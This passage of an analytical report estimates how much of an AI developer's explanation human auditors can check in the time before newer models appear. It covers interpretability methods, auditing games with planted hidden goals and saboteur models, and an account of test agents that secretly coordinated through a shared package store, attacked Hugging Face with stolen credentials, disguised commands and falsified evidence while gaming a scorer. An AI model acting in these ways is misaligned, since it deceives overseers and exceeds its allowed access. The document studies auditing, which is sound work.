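An audit of the leading AI model that takes more than about seven weeks will typically end after a stronger model has appeared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and records which model has the highest score at any time. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between then and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days. In seven weeks, or 35 working days, one auditor can check about 300,000 words at c = 10.

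This is only a rough guide to how much time an auditor has. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the increase is well within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 in February 2026, against 154.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro two months earlier, although the uncertainty interval around each score spans about ten points. Epoch AI says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes GPT-4's long lead partly to how exceptional it was at launch. Most importantly, people keep using a model after a rival overtakes it, so an audit finished in the tenth week may still be useful.

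An auditor usually deals with one company, and single companies release models at a pace similar to that of the index, which mixes many. According to Epoch AI's table, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and followed it with versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days. METR finished its review of the report on Opus 4.6 six weeks before Anthropic released the next version.

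The table converts these periods into words for one person working six hours a day.

| Period | Working days | Words checked, c = 10 | Words checked, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, roughly as reported for o3 | 5 | 43,000 | 8,600 |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | 15 | 129,000 | 26,000 |
| Median time at the top of Epoch AI's index | 35 | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Apollo's four months at OpenAI | 73 | 625,000 | 125,000 |
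| Six months, as for GPT-4 | 110 | 940,000 | 190,000 |

In one week, an auditor could not check a text as long as the European privacy law, and in six months they could check only about one and a half times the length of *War and Peace*. So in a "realistic time", one auditor can check between 40,000 and a million words at c = 10, and a fifth as many if the material is difficult.

These periods show how long developers let outsiders work, and most of that work was not reading. Evaluators typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about how a model behaves in other settings. An explanation of what the system is aiming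 at might help, but checking it would use some of the weeks available for tests.

Auditors also need time to read some work more than once. METR, for example, had to look at the Opus 4.6 report again after Anthropic revised it. Loosmore's formula assumes that the agent has succeeded at its task, and he notes that when it fails, reviewing turns into a new round of work. An auditor who finds a serious mistake early will probably spend part of the remaining time on the corrected version.

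### Expertise, the checking factor and deadlines

Three of the four premises are about quantities that can change: how much a person takes in per hour, how much longer checking takes than reading, and how many hours there are.

An explanation is effectively shorter for an expert auditor, who can therefore take in more. Loosmore describes the same effect as a higher rate, because each unit of communication carries more meaning when two parties share more context. Reading time depends on length divided by rate, so an auditor's knowledge can be treated as either a shorter text or faster intake, but treating it as both would count it twice.

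A newcomer would need 35 days to check a 300,000-word explanation at c = 10. If 200,000 of those words describe standard test procedures that an expert auditor knows well, she can check that part at about reading speed, in a little over two days. She can't skip it, because she has to confirm that the procedures really are standard. The other 100,000 words take her about 12 days, so the whole job takes 14, less than half the newcomer's time. As usual with chunking, she may miss a small departure from the standard.

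An auditor who has spent a year on one company's models will check her next report on them faster than her first, so a specialist can check slightly more than the annual budget suggests. But some of what she has learned goes out of date as each new model replaces the last.

Loosmore expects larger gains from better presentation. He claims that a well-designed dashboard or diagram can convey "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than prose, because people can take in a picture all at once. He offers no measurement and admits that nobody has characterised this visual capacity well. The evidence so far is against him, since viewers in Sziklai's experiment could name very few of the drawings they glimpsed.

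The checking factor, c, is much less certain than reading speed. The earlier estimates range from about 3.5 to about 70, or from about 24,500 words a day down to about 1,200. It will also vary from page to page within an audit. A paragraph of definitions may take little longer to check than to read, while a one-line claim such as Anthropic's "none of 16" can take reviewers hours to check.

The formula also uses the same c for long and short texts, which is probably wrong. A report with ten times as many claims has about a hundred times as many pairs of claims that might conflict. No auditor compares every pair, but an auditor looking for contradictions has more to search and remember as the text grows. If c rises with length, the yearly budgets overstate the longest single explanation that one person could verify, and the daily budgets are more reliable.

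Testing deadlines are a choice, and the same company gave testers six months for one model and days for another about two years later. NPR notes that developers may postpone a release if testing shows undesirable behaviour. The exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was not tied to releases. METR assessed the participating companies and their most capable internal models. It designed the exercise to recur periodically and held a second one between August and October.

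An audit can also begin earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A misaligned model might do its worst damage inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. OpenAI gives a somewhat different account of past practice, saying that it has supported independent tests on early versions since the launch of GPT-4. An auditor who starts during training has more weeks to work without delaying the release.

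Doubling the deadline or halving c only doubles the length an auditor can verify. At c = 10, one auditor would need more than five years to check a ten-million-word explanation from a developer. Even if she worked three times faster and had 14 weeks instead of seven, she would cover less than a fifth of it.

### Whether an auditor must take in everything

The weakest premise is that an auditor must take in the whole explanation. Changing any of the others moves the limit by some factor, but dropping this one can remove the limit. A certificate is a comparatively small object whose correctness guarantees a larger claim. If the ten million words contained a 30,000-word section that served as a certificate for the rest, the auditor could check it in three and a half days at c = 10. The developer could then add another ten million words without adding to her checking time, so long as that section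 stayed the same length.

The premise that an auditor must take in everything also differs in kind from the others. Reading speeds and checking factors are measurements that a better experiment could improve. Whether this premise holds depends on what the explanation is like and what the auditor has to find out.

Her task may be much narrower than judging every sentence. Take the charity that went through a year's transactions to explain the change in its bank balance. If the auditor only wants to know whether the closing balance is right, a letter from the bank is enough, and she needn't read any transactions. She has then verified the conclusion but not the explanation. To judge whether the explanation is correct, she needs to know what would make it incorrect. A misspelt payee makes a sentence false but doesn't affect the explanation of the balance. A payment to the treasurer's brother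 may not affect the arithmetic either, but the auditor should find it.

If an error could be anywhere in an explanation, the auditor has to check all of it before accepting it, but she can reject it as soon as she finds one serious error. The budgets in the tables therefore apply to explanations that turn out to be correct. Checking a good report of a million words takes six months, though a bad one of that length may be rejected on the first afternoon.

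Auditors already work without reading everything. Under terms that thezvi quotes, METR is to assess OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. METR's access includes sampling the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the records of what the model did, and it will choose its own priorities within the run. How much confidence a sample justifies depends on how the problems are distributed. If one record in ten shows misbehaviour, reading a few dozen records will almost certainly reveal it, but a sample of that size will probably miss something the model did once.

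Loosmore goes further and argues that, in the limit, human review time falls to zero because automated checks and other AI agents take over the work. That may happen for routine tasks with a clear right answer. But an auditor would then be relying on the checkers instead of the author of the explanation, and she has verified the explanation only if she has good grounds for believing that the checkers work. Other AI agents may share the author's blind spots, especially if the same company trained them in the same way. Loosmore doesn't discuss this, since he is interested in how much human labour agents can replace and assumes that their memory is reliable.

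The premise is close to true for an explanation made of many separate claims, any one of which could be false without affecting the others. One example is a prose account of an AI system's aims, with a paragraph on each of a thousand observed behaviours. If the system pursued a hidden aim in only one kind of situation, the account might be accurate on 999 behaviours and wrong on the one that mattered, and reading the accurate paragraphs would not help the auditor find the wrong one.

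## How long explanations of AI systems are, and how long people take to check them

The most complete account of an AI system is the system itself, including its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its outputs. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At the yearly ceiling of 47.5 million bits, one person would need about 337,000 working years, or more than 8,000 careers, to take them in. Developers can often store weights with fewer bits without losing much performance, so the real information content may be lower, but at 4 bits each it would still take about 84,000 working years.

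Nobody proposes that people read a model's weights, partly because it would take too long. Even someone who had read them all would not know what the model was aiming at, because each weight is a multiplier whose effect depends on the input and on many other weights. Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that researchers know the precise computations that lead from a language model's input to its output but still find them very hard to interpret. An auditor would also have nothing to verify in the weights, because they are the model itself, not a description of it that could be wrong.

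A usable explanation has to be far shorter than the weights. One auditor can check about 300,000 words at c = 10 in seven weeks, the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. That is 1.5 million bits, or roughly a ten-millionth of the weights. An explanation that short can be exact only if nearly all the detail in the weights is irrelevant to what the auditor wants to know. Otherwise it leaves something out, and the auditor has to judge whether the omission matters.

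### Dictionaries of features

Researchers who try to explain how models work internally would like to start with neurons, the model's smallest computing units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's neuron layers. This network has a very large number of units, called features, and the training penalises it for using many of them at once. Many features correspond to a concept that a person can recognise. The team trained networks with 300,000 to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

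Features don't come with names, so a researcher labels one by looking at the passages of text that activate it and the words it makes more likely, then writing a short description, such as "in an acronym". According to *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), all earlier work on tracing a model's computations relied on ad-hoc human interpretation of this sort. Software can now write the labels, but Birardi and Paulo report that often nobody tests them by changing the feature and checking how the output changes.

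If each of 30 million features had a ten-word label, the labels would total 300 million words. One person would need 16 years to read them and nearly 160 to check them at c = 10. That rate allows only 25 seconds per label, which is hardly enough time to look at the passages the label is based on. The labels would also list only the concepts available to the model, so an auditor who wants to know what the model does with those concepts needs a different kind of explanation.

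### One output at a time

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows which features contributed to one output. Its nodes are the active features, the pieces of the prompt, the possible outputs and some error terms. Each edge has a number for how strongly one node affected another.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the prompt contains the name of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model continues with "DAG". In the simplified graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that favour that word's first letter in the right position. Those features feed another that favours "DAG", and further features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym. A reader can follow this in a minute. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that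 it acts through attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier words to draw on, and their method does not explain attention.

The full graphs are much larger. About a hundred features are active at each position in the text, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The team wrote a procedure that keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the team considers too much to interpret all at once. For a graph with 30,000 edges, recording the strength of each on a 16-step scale takes 120,000 bits. A person taking in ten bits per second would need more than three hours for the strengths alone.

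People use an interactive display to follow the main paths and group similar features instead of reading every edge, but this is still slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports "a few hours of human effort" per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes a later estimate of about two hours for an experienced person, from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Both figures are practitioners' impressions, not timings from an experiment, and the second may be lower because of practice more than better tools.

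At two hours per graph, one person could interpret 660 graphs in a working year. Each graph explains a single word-piece of output. A 1,000-word answer has about 1,400 word-pieces, so interpreting a graph for each would take 2,800 hours, or more than two years. Auditors would not want a graph for every word-piece, since most are easy to predict, but they would have to choose which to examine, and a model's aims may not show in the ones that look interesting. Anthropic acknowledged that the method would have to improve, perhaps with AI assistance, before it could handle the thousands of words of reasoning that newer models produce.

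Software has since taken over some of this work. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, language models group and describe the features in a graph, and by automated measures the resulting groups are as interpretable as those made by people. The software annotated 200 graphs from Wikipedia text, and another language model picked out those worth a person's time. It was also tested on 100 prompts that need an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model has to get to Texas before it can get to Austin. The software found the intermediate step in 97 of the prompts. That rate is high, but the researchers knew in advance which step to look for, and an auditor looking for an unknown aim has no answer to compare with.

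Checking a graph can be easier than producing it. Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This kind of experiment gives strong evidence for one step of an explanation, and the person running it doesn't need to have interpreted the rest of the graph.

### What a shorter explanation loses

The graphs lose accuracy in several places before anyone reads them. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neuron layers of the 18-layer model with their largest dictionary, the combined system chose the same next word-piece as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test excluded easy cases by covering only word-pieces that the original model got right without being very confident. For an individual graph, the team adds corrections that make the output match exactly, but a matching output doesn't prove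 that the mechanism is the same. When they perturbed features, the model generally reacted as the graphs predicted, with some deviations. Anthropic concluded that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the total computation.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) tried to measure this trade-off between length and accuracy directly. It proposed judging a dictionary by how many bits it takes to communicate the model's internal state with it. Until then, researchers had mostly preferred dictionaries with fewer features active at once, a measure that ignores the size of the dictionary. Identifying one feature among 30 million takes about 25 bits, and listing a hundred of them in any order takes about 2,000, without recording how active each one is. The word-piece that activated them carries only about 3.7 bits, by Zhong and colleagues' estimate. A complete list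 of active features would thus contain several hundred times as many bits as the word-piece, and a person would need over three minutes to take it in. The list could be shortened because features tend to occur together in patterns, but a reader would first have to learn the patterns.

*Interpretability as Compression* also argues that an explanation is interpretable only if a reader can understand each feature separately and then add them up. Working memory imposes a similar requirement, because an auditor can consider only a few interacting parts at once. The paper's own test was modest, using a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Where the two measures disagreed, minimising the number of bits gave more intuitive features.

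*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest numbers, because it studies models small enough for people to understand almost completely. The researchers trained the models to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has 8,320 weights, which at 16 bits each a person could take in within four hours. The researchers found that the models give much more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most. They then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. For any part of the model the explanation did not cover, they had to assume that it reduced accuracy as much as it possibly could.

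The table gives averages over 151 models that differ only in the random numbers at the start of their training. Length is the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to check the proof.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 per cent |
| Use the model's division into three parts | 2²⁵ | 95.3 per cent |
| Use most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2 per cent |
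| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9 per cent |

The models get 99.9 per cent of answers right in every row, and only the accuracy guaranteed by the proof falls. Understanding that a model has three parts shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by under five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points more. The explanation is correct in outline, but the models also contain small irregularities that look like noise. An auditor who doesn't know how these combine has to assume the worst case, in which the total error grows quickly. Gross and colleagues found signs that shortening a proof weakened its guarantee less when the explanation was more faithful to the model.

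These lengths measure a computer's work, so they can't be used to estimate an auditor's reading time. A person who relies on such a proof still has to understand why the computation gives a lower bound, but that argument is much shorter than the computation. The experiment illustrates that one sentence can correctly describe what a model does, while the evidence that the sentence covers everything may be far longer.

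*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to test whether an explanation of a model is accurate and simple, however researchers found it. Other researchers have since obtained useful proofs for models that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. People wrote those proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. That paper tries to derive proofs from a feature dictionary instead.

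Even a very high percentage may not reassure an auditor looking for a hidden aim. The percentage is an average, and the shortest explanation that reaches a given percentage will tend to omit whatever is rare.

### Searching for a planted aim

People usually want a model's aims explained in ordinary sentences, and the easiest way to get such an explanation is to ask the model, but its answers aren't reliable. When Claude added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers found one path in the network that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation took seconds to read, and an auditor could have confirmed every step of the arithmetic without discovering that Claude had calculated the sum differently.

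Auditors therefore have to look for aims themselves. To test whether they can, Anthropic researchers in 2025 trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to teams of other researchers to investigate. The goal was to cater to the biases of a second model, which scores a language model's answers during training. The trained model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly. Anthropic reported that it found features connected with appeasing these biases when it looked inside the model.

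Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and experts are hard to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents built for the same task. An agent working alone found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time, partly because it tended to fix on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person then had to review.

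*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and broader test built from 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country, and was further trained not to confess. An AI investigator could write about 25,000 word-pieces during its inquiry and then had to make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, it succeeded in 58 per cent. Feature dictionaries gave it little help on any kind of model.

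The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and others from example conversations that displayed it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on the models trained on documents. On the models trained on examples, the best tools had only a small advantage, which largely disappeared when the training against confession was stricter. Success rates in such exercises therefore depend partly on how someone hid the behaviour. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

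*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes the most carefully timed exercise involving a person. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the other two.

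Reading every transcript in two hours would have left him less than four seconds for each, so he used the agent's scores to find the transcripts that looked worst and read some of those. Without him, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of notes into one report and a set of average scores. Many transcripts contained other odd behaviour, so the averages hid the few that showed sabotage.

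Treutlein and colleagues caution that they hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. One transcript even contained the model's reasoning about its "hidden goal" of sabotage. The result is good evidence that a skilled person with a good index can find open misbehaviour quickly, but the exercise didn't test a model that behaves well whenever it seems to be under examination.

Such models would be harder to catch with artificial scenarios. An automated auditor generally invents its scenarios, and according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), these can be contrived or inconsistent enough to reveal that they are tests. To avoid this, the paper's method starts each audit from a real coding session.

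### METR's inquiry into 1,200 agents

A real, unplanted case arose in July 2026, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many had impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat they discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

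OpenAI asked outsiders to find out what the agents had done and why. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

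If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, they would contain about 900 million words, which one person would take 48 years to read. Three people reading for six hours a day could read 1.5 million words in six days, or about one word in 600.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent directing a tree of others, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents searched for patterns, sorted messages into categories and selected a small number of passages for people to examine. The investigators spot-checked what they could, ran experiments and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Over the six days, the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, one person could read that in about 35 hours, but checking it at c = 10 would take 58 working days, and the team had a total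 of 18.

Spot checks were also harder than one would expect from the word counts, because messages on the board were often unintelligible without a lot of context. The first one contained little more than a task number and the words "no consumer" and "seek idea", meaning that the flaw the agent was supposed to use could not produce the output it needed. Other agents seemed to understand messages like this at once, possibly because they were copies of the same models working on similar tasks. In the terms used earlier, the messages had a shorter effective length for the agents than for people.

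METR reports that it had to defer substantially to the analysis agents, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But no human researcher could have done the work in the time available, and the investigators believe the analysis agents let them understand the incident far faster.

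There was also a problem that more time would not have solved. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they had successfully disguised at least one action by making one command look like another, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

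The published report is about 43,000 words long. An auditor could read it in three hours and check it in about a week at c = 10, but only for internal consistency, because OpenAI holds the transcripts. The investigators' private report quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, so the published report paraphrases some of the others. A member of the public who accepts the report's account of the agents' motives is trusting three people, who relied on software they could only partly check.

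### Aims that nobody planted

Experimenters chose each planted aim and wrote it down before the audit began, and most of the aims fit into a few words. A person who had the list of 14 behaviours in AuditBench would need 3.8 bits to name the right one. Deciding which of five models are saboteurs takes at most 5 bits. The AuditBench investigator doesn't have the list, so its task is much harder, but it can still give the correct answer in a phrase. Anthropic's researchers warn that behaviours planted for an experiment may not be representative of those in real models.

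METR's account of the agents' motives is more complicated. It concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. To understand why, a reader has to know that many of the tasks were impossible, and that the agents could already produce the right secret string for any task because they had reconstructed how the test generated them. After reading a paper about the test, they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did not do this. The agents' aim therefore depended on a false belief, the paper behind it and what other agents had already tried. An auditor with ten guesses and no transcripts would probably not have guessed it.

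This example doesn't show that unplanted aims are always harder to find. The agents wrote down a lot of their reasoning and discussed their plans openly with one another, whereas the models in AuditBench had been trained not to confess. METR also investigated after a known attack, so it knew there was something to explain and roughly when it had happened.

Auditors in the exercises with planted problems had a similar advantage. Every model in AuditBench hides something, as did three of the five in the sabotage exercise. In an ordinary pre-release audit, the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and people who search for rare things give up sooner. An audit that finds nothing is therefore harder to interpret than the success rates from these exercises might suggest, because none of the exercises measured how often an auditor misses a hidden aim when almost every model is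 harmless.

An aim could also be hard to state because it depends on circumstances. Suppose a model would interfere with its successor's training only if it had access to the training code, the change would alter its own values, and no person was likely to review the work that day. An auditor who tested each condition separately would see nothing wrong. She would have to think of all three and test them together.

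## What a team of auditors can check

One auditor can check roughly a million words in six months if the material is no harder than c = 10. Checking more text, or finishing sooner, takes more people. A team can divide the text, which saves time, or have several members check the same pages, which catches more errors, but more hours on one leave fewer for the other.

### Dividing the text

Suppose that a developer supplies an explanation of a million words. At 8,568 checked words a day, one auditor needs about 117 working days. If the text consisted of claims that had nothing to do with one another, ten auditors could finish it in under 12. But most explanations contain material that everybody needs, such as definitions, a description of the system and an outline of the whole argument. If this shared material makes up 2 per cent of the text, or 20,000 words, each auditor spends 2.33 days checking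 it before turning to their own part. The other 980,000 words would take one person 114.4 days, so the time in days for a team of n auditors is

T(n) = 2.33 + 114.4/n

Ten auditors need about 13.8 days and a hundred need about 3.5, but no team of any size can finish in fewer than 2.3. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a job that processors can't share limits how much extra processors can speed it up. Here the maximum speedup is 50-fold. The hundred auditors do 348 days of work between them, three times what one auditor would need, because all of them check the same 20,000 words. Some of that repetition is useful, since a mistake in the definitions could undermine every other part.

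The shared part probably grows with the team. An auditor who notices that chapter 7 leaves out some of the incidents in chapter 2 has to tell whoever is checking chapter 2. Suppose that every auditor writes a 1,000-word note on their own part, and that all the others check the note as carefully as they check the original text. Each colleague then adds 0.117 days to everybody's work:

T(n) = 2.33 + 114.4/n + 0.117(n − 1)

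| Auditors | Possible pairs | Days if the shared part is fixed | Days if everyone checks everyone's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 117 | 117 |
| 10 | 45 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 31 | 465 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3.5 | 15.0 |

When there are notes to check, the fastest team has about 31 members, and a hundred auditors take slightly longer than ten. Beyond 31, each new person adds more work for their colleagues than they take away. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, made the general point in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of those who train them, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, any of which may need to talk.

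The speed of a large team therefore depends on how much its members trust one another. If the auditors only read the notes, at ordinary reading speed, the fastest team has about 99 members and finishes in 4.6 days. That is roughly half the time 31 auditors need when they check the notes.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the same trade-off for people who work with AI agents. As the team grows, each person's share of the work shrinks, but the effort of keeping everyone consistent rises with the number of colleagues and with how much each of them produces. In its example, the best team size falls from 100 people without AI to 18 people whose agents multiply their output by ten, because each member has more of the others' output to absorb. Liang chose the effort values for illustration rather than measuring them, and the 1,000-word notes are just as arbitrary, so we can be more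 confident that a best size exists than in any particular number.

Dividing a text among auditors also hides contradictions. If ten auditors take 20 claims each from the 200-claim report described earlier, a single auditor reads both claims in only 1,900 of the 19,900 possible pairs. In the other 18,000, the two claims go to different auditors, and neither will notice a conflict unless one of them happens to mention the right detail. The same problem arises when an aim appears only if several conditions hold together and each auditor studies just one condition.

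A sensible team leader would therefore give parts that interact to the same person. This works for the charity's 200 transactions, which an auditor can split into ten runs of 20 as long as someone confirms that each run starts with the previous run's closing balance. It doesn't work for the eight interacting settings.

### Checking the same text more than once

If one auditor finds each error with probability p, and n auditors check the same text independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a given error is

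1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, about the rate at which medical reviewers found planted errors, two auditors find 51 per cent of the errors, five find 83 per cent and ten find 97 per cent. By this formula, ten careless auditors do almost as well as one perfect auditor, but only if their misses are independent.

Errors differ in how hard they are to see, and this alone violates the assumption. Suppose half of the errors are easy, so that each auditor finds any given one with probability 0.5, and half are hard, with probability 0.1. A single auditor still finds 30 per cent on average. Five auditors find 97 per cent of the easy errors but only 41 per cent of the hard ones, or 69 per cent overall. Whenever errors vary in difficulty, the simple formula overstates what a group will find, because the extra auditors mostly find the easy errors again.

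Shared training makes this worse. If everyone on the team learned the same methods from the same teachers, they may all fail to recognise some of the same errors. Suppose the whole team would miss 40 per cent of the errors, and each auditor has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the others. One auditor again finds 30 per cent on average. Five find 58 per cent, and adding more auditors with the same training can't raise the figure above 60 per cent. Medical reviewers may share checking habits, since the planted error they caught most often was one on their standard checklists.

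Fagan's code inspections come closest to testing the formula. Teams of four found 82 per cent of the known errors, which is what four independent inspectors would achieve if each found about 35 per cent. That rate is plausible, but inspectors in a meeting prompt one another, so the match doesn't show that they found errors independently.

A team can estimate how many errors it has missed by having two people check the same pages separately. Suppose one lists 12 errors, the other lists 10, and 6 errors appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's errors, so if the two are independent, she probably found about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If the auditors tend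 to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low, because their lists overlap more than independent lists would.

The problem is worst when the extra checkers are copies of one AI model. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn that using AI to check AI produces false confidence, because shared blind spots pass from one system to the next. METR's analysis agents, for example, tended to side with the agents they were studying, and running more of them would not have added a different point of view.

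Checking the text more than once also takes longer. Fifty auditors who divide the million-word text among themselves finish in about 4.6 days, with one auditor checking each part, and find 30 per cent of the errors. If they form ten groups of five and everyone in a group checks the same part, they take 13.8 days and find at most 83 per cent.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The longest test of what a team can check comes from pure mathematics. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all other finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

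According to *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012), more than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof of that sentence for over 30 years. When they declared it complete in 1981, it consisted of 300 to 500 articles, totaling 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages. The ranges are wide because the mathematicians had never listed exactly which papers belonged to the proof.

At 400 words to a page, the proof has two to four million words. A specialist working at c = 50 would need five to eleven years of full-time work to check it. That is within a career, so the proof is not strictly too long for one person to check. But the specialist would face the usual problem of forgetting the early papers, and would do no other mathematics during those years.

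The proof had a serious gap when group theorists declared it complete. One large case, on what are called quasithin groups, rested on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually proved the whole case from scratch, in two volumes published in 2004 that total more than 1,200 pages. By then, other mathematicians had relied on the theorem for more than 20 years.

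The theorem turned out to be true, but a referee could have checked every published article in the proof and found no fault, because the problem was a missing article. Each specialist could reasonably believe that someone else had dealt with that case. Whoever divides a text among auditors therefore also has to check that the parts together cover everything, a claim that appears in none of the parts.

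Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up the plan for the classification, began to rewrite the proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon so that later generations could examine it. He died in 1992, and in 2015 the group was still part way through (Thomas 2015, *Rewriting the enormous theorem*). The new version may run to about 7,000 pages, which would not be much shorter than the original. Its advantage is that readers will find the argument in one place and in order, and will not need to know which of several hundred articles to consult.

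The authors are in a hurry because much of that knowledge is in people's heads. Steingart stresses how much the project depended on face-to-face contact, and writes of the "uninvention" of the proof. The articles would remain in libraries, but once the last specialists died, perhaps nobody would know how to fit them together. An audit team can lose its results in the same way, and much sooner, if its members change jobs before writing down why they accepted each part.

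### Whether a team verifies what no member has checked

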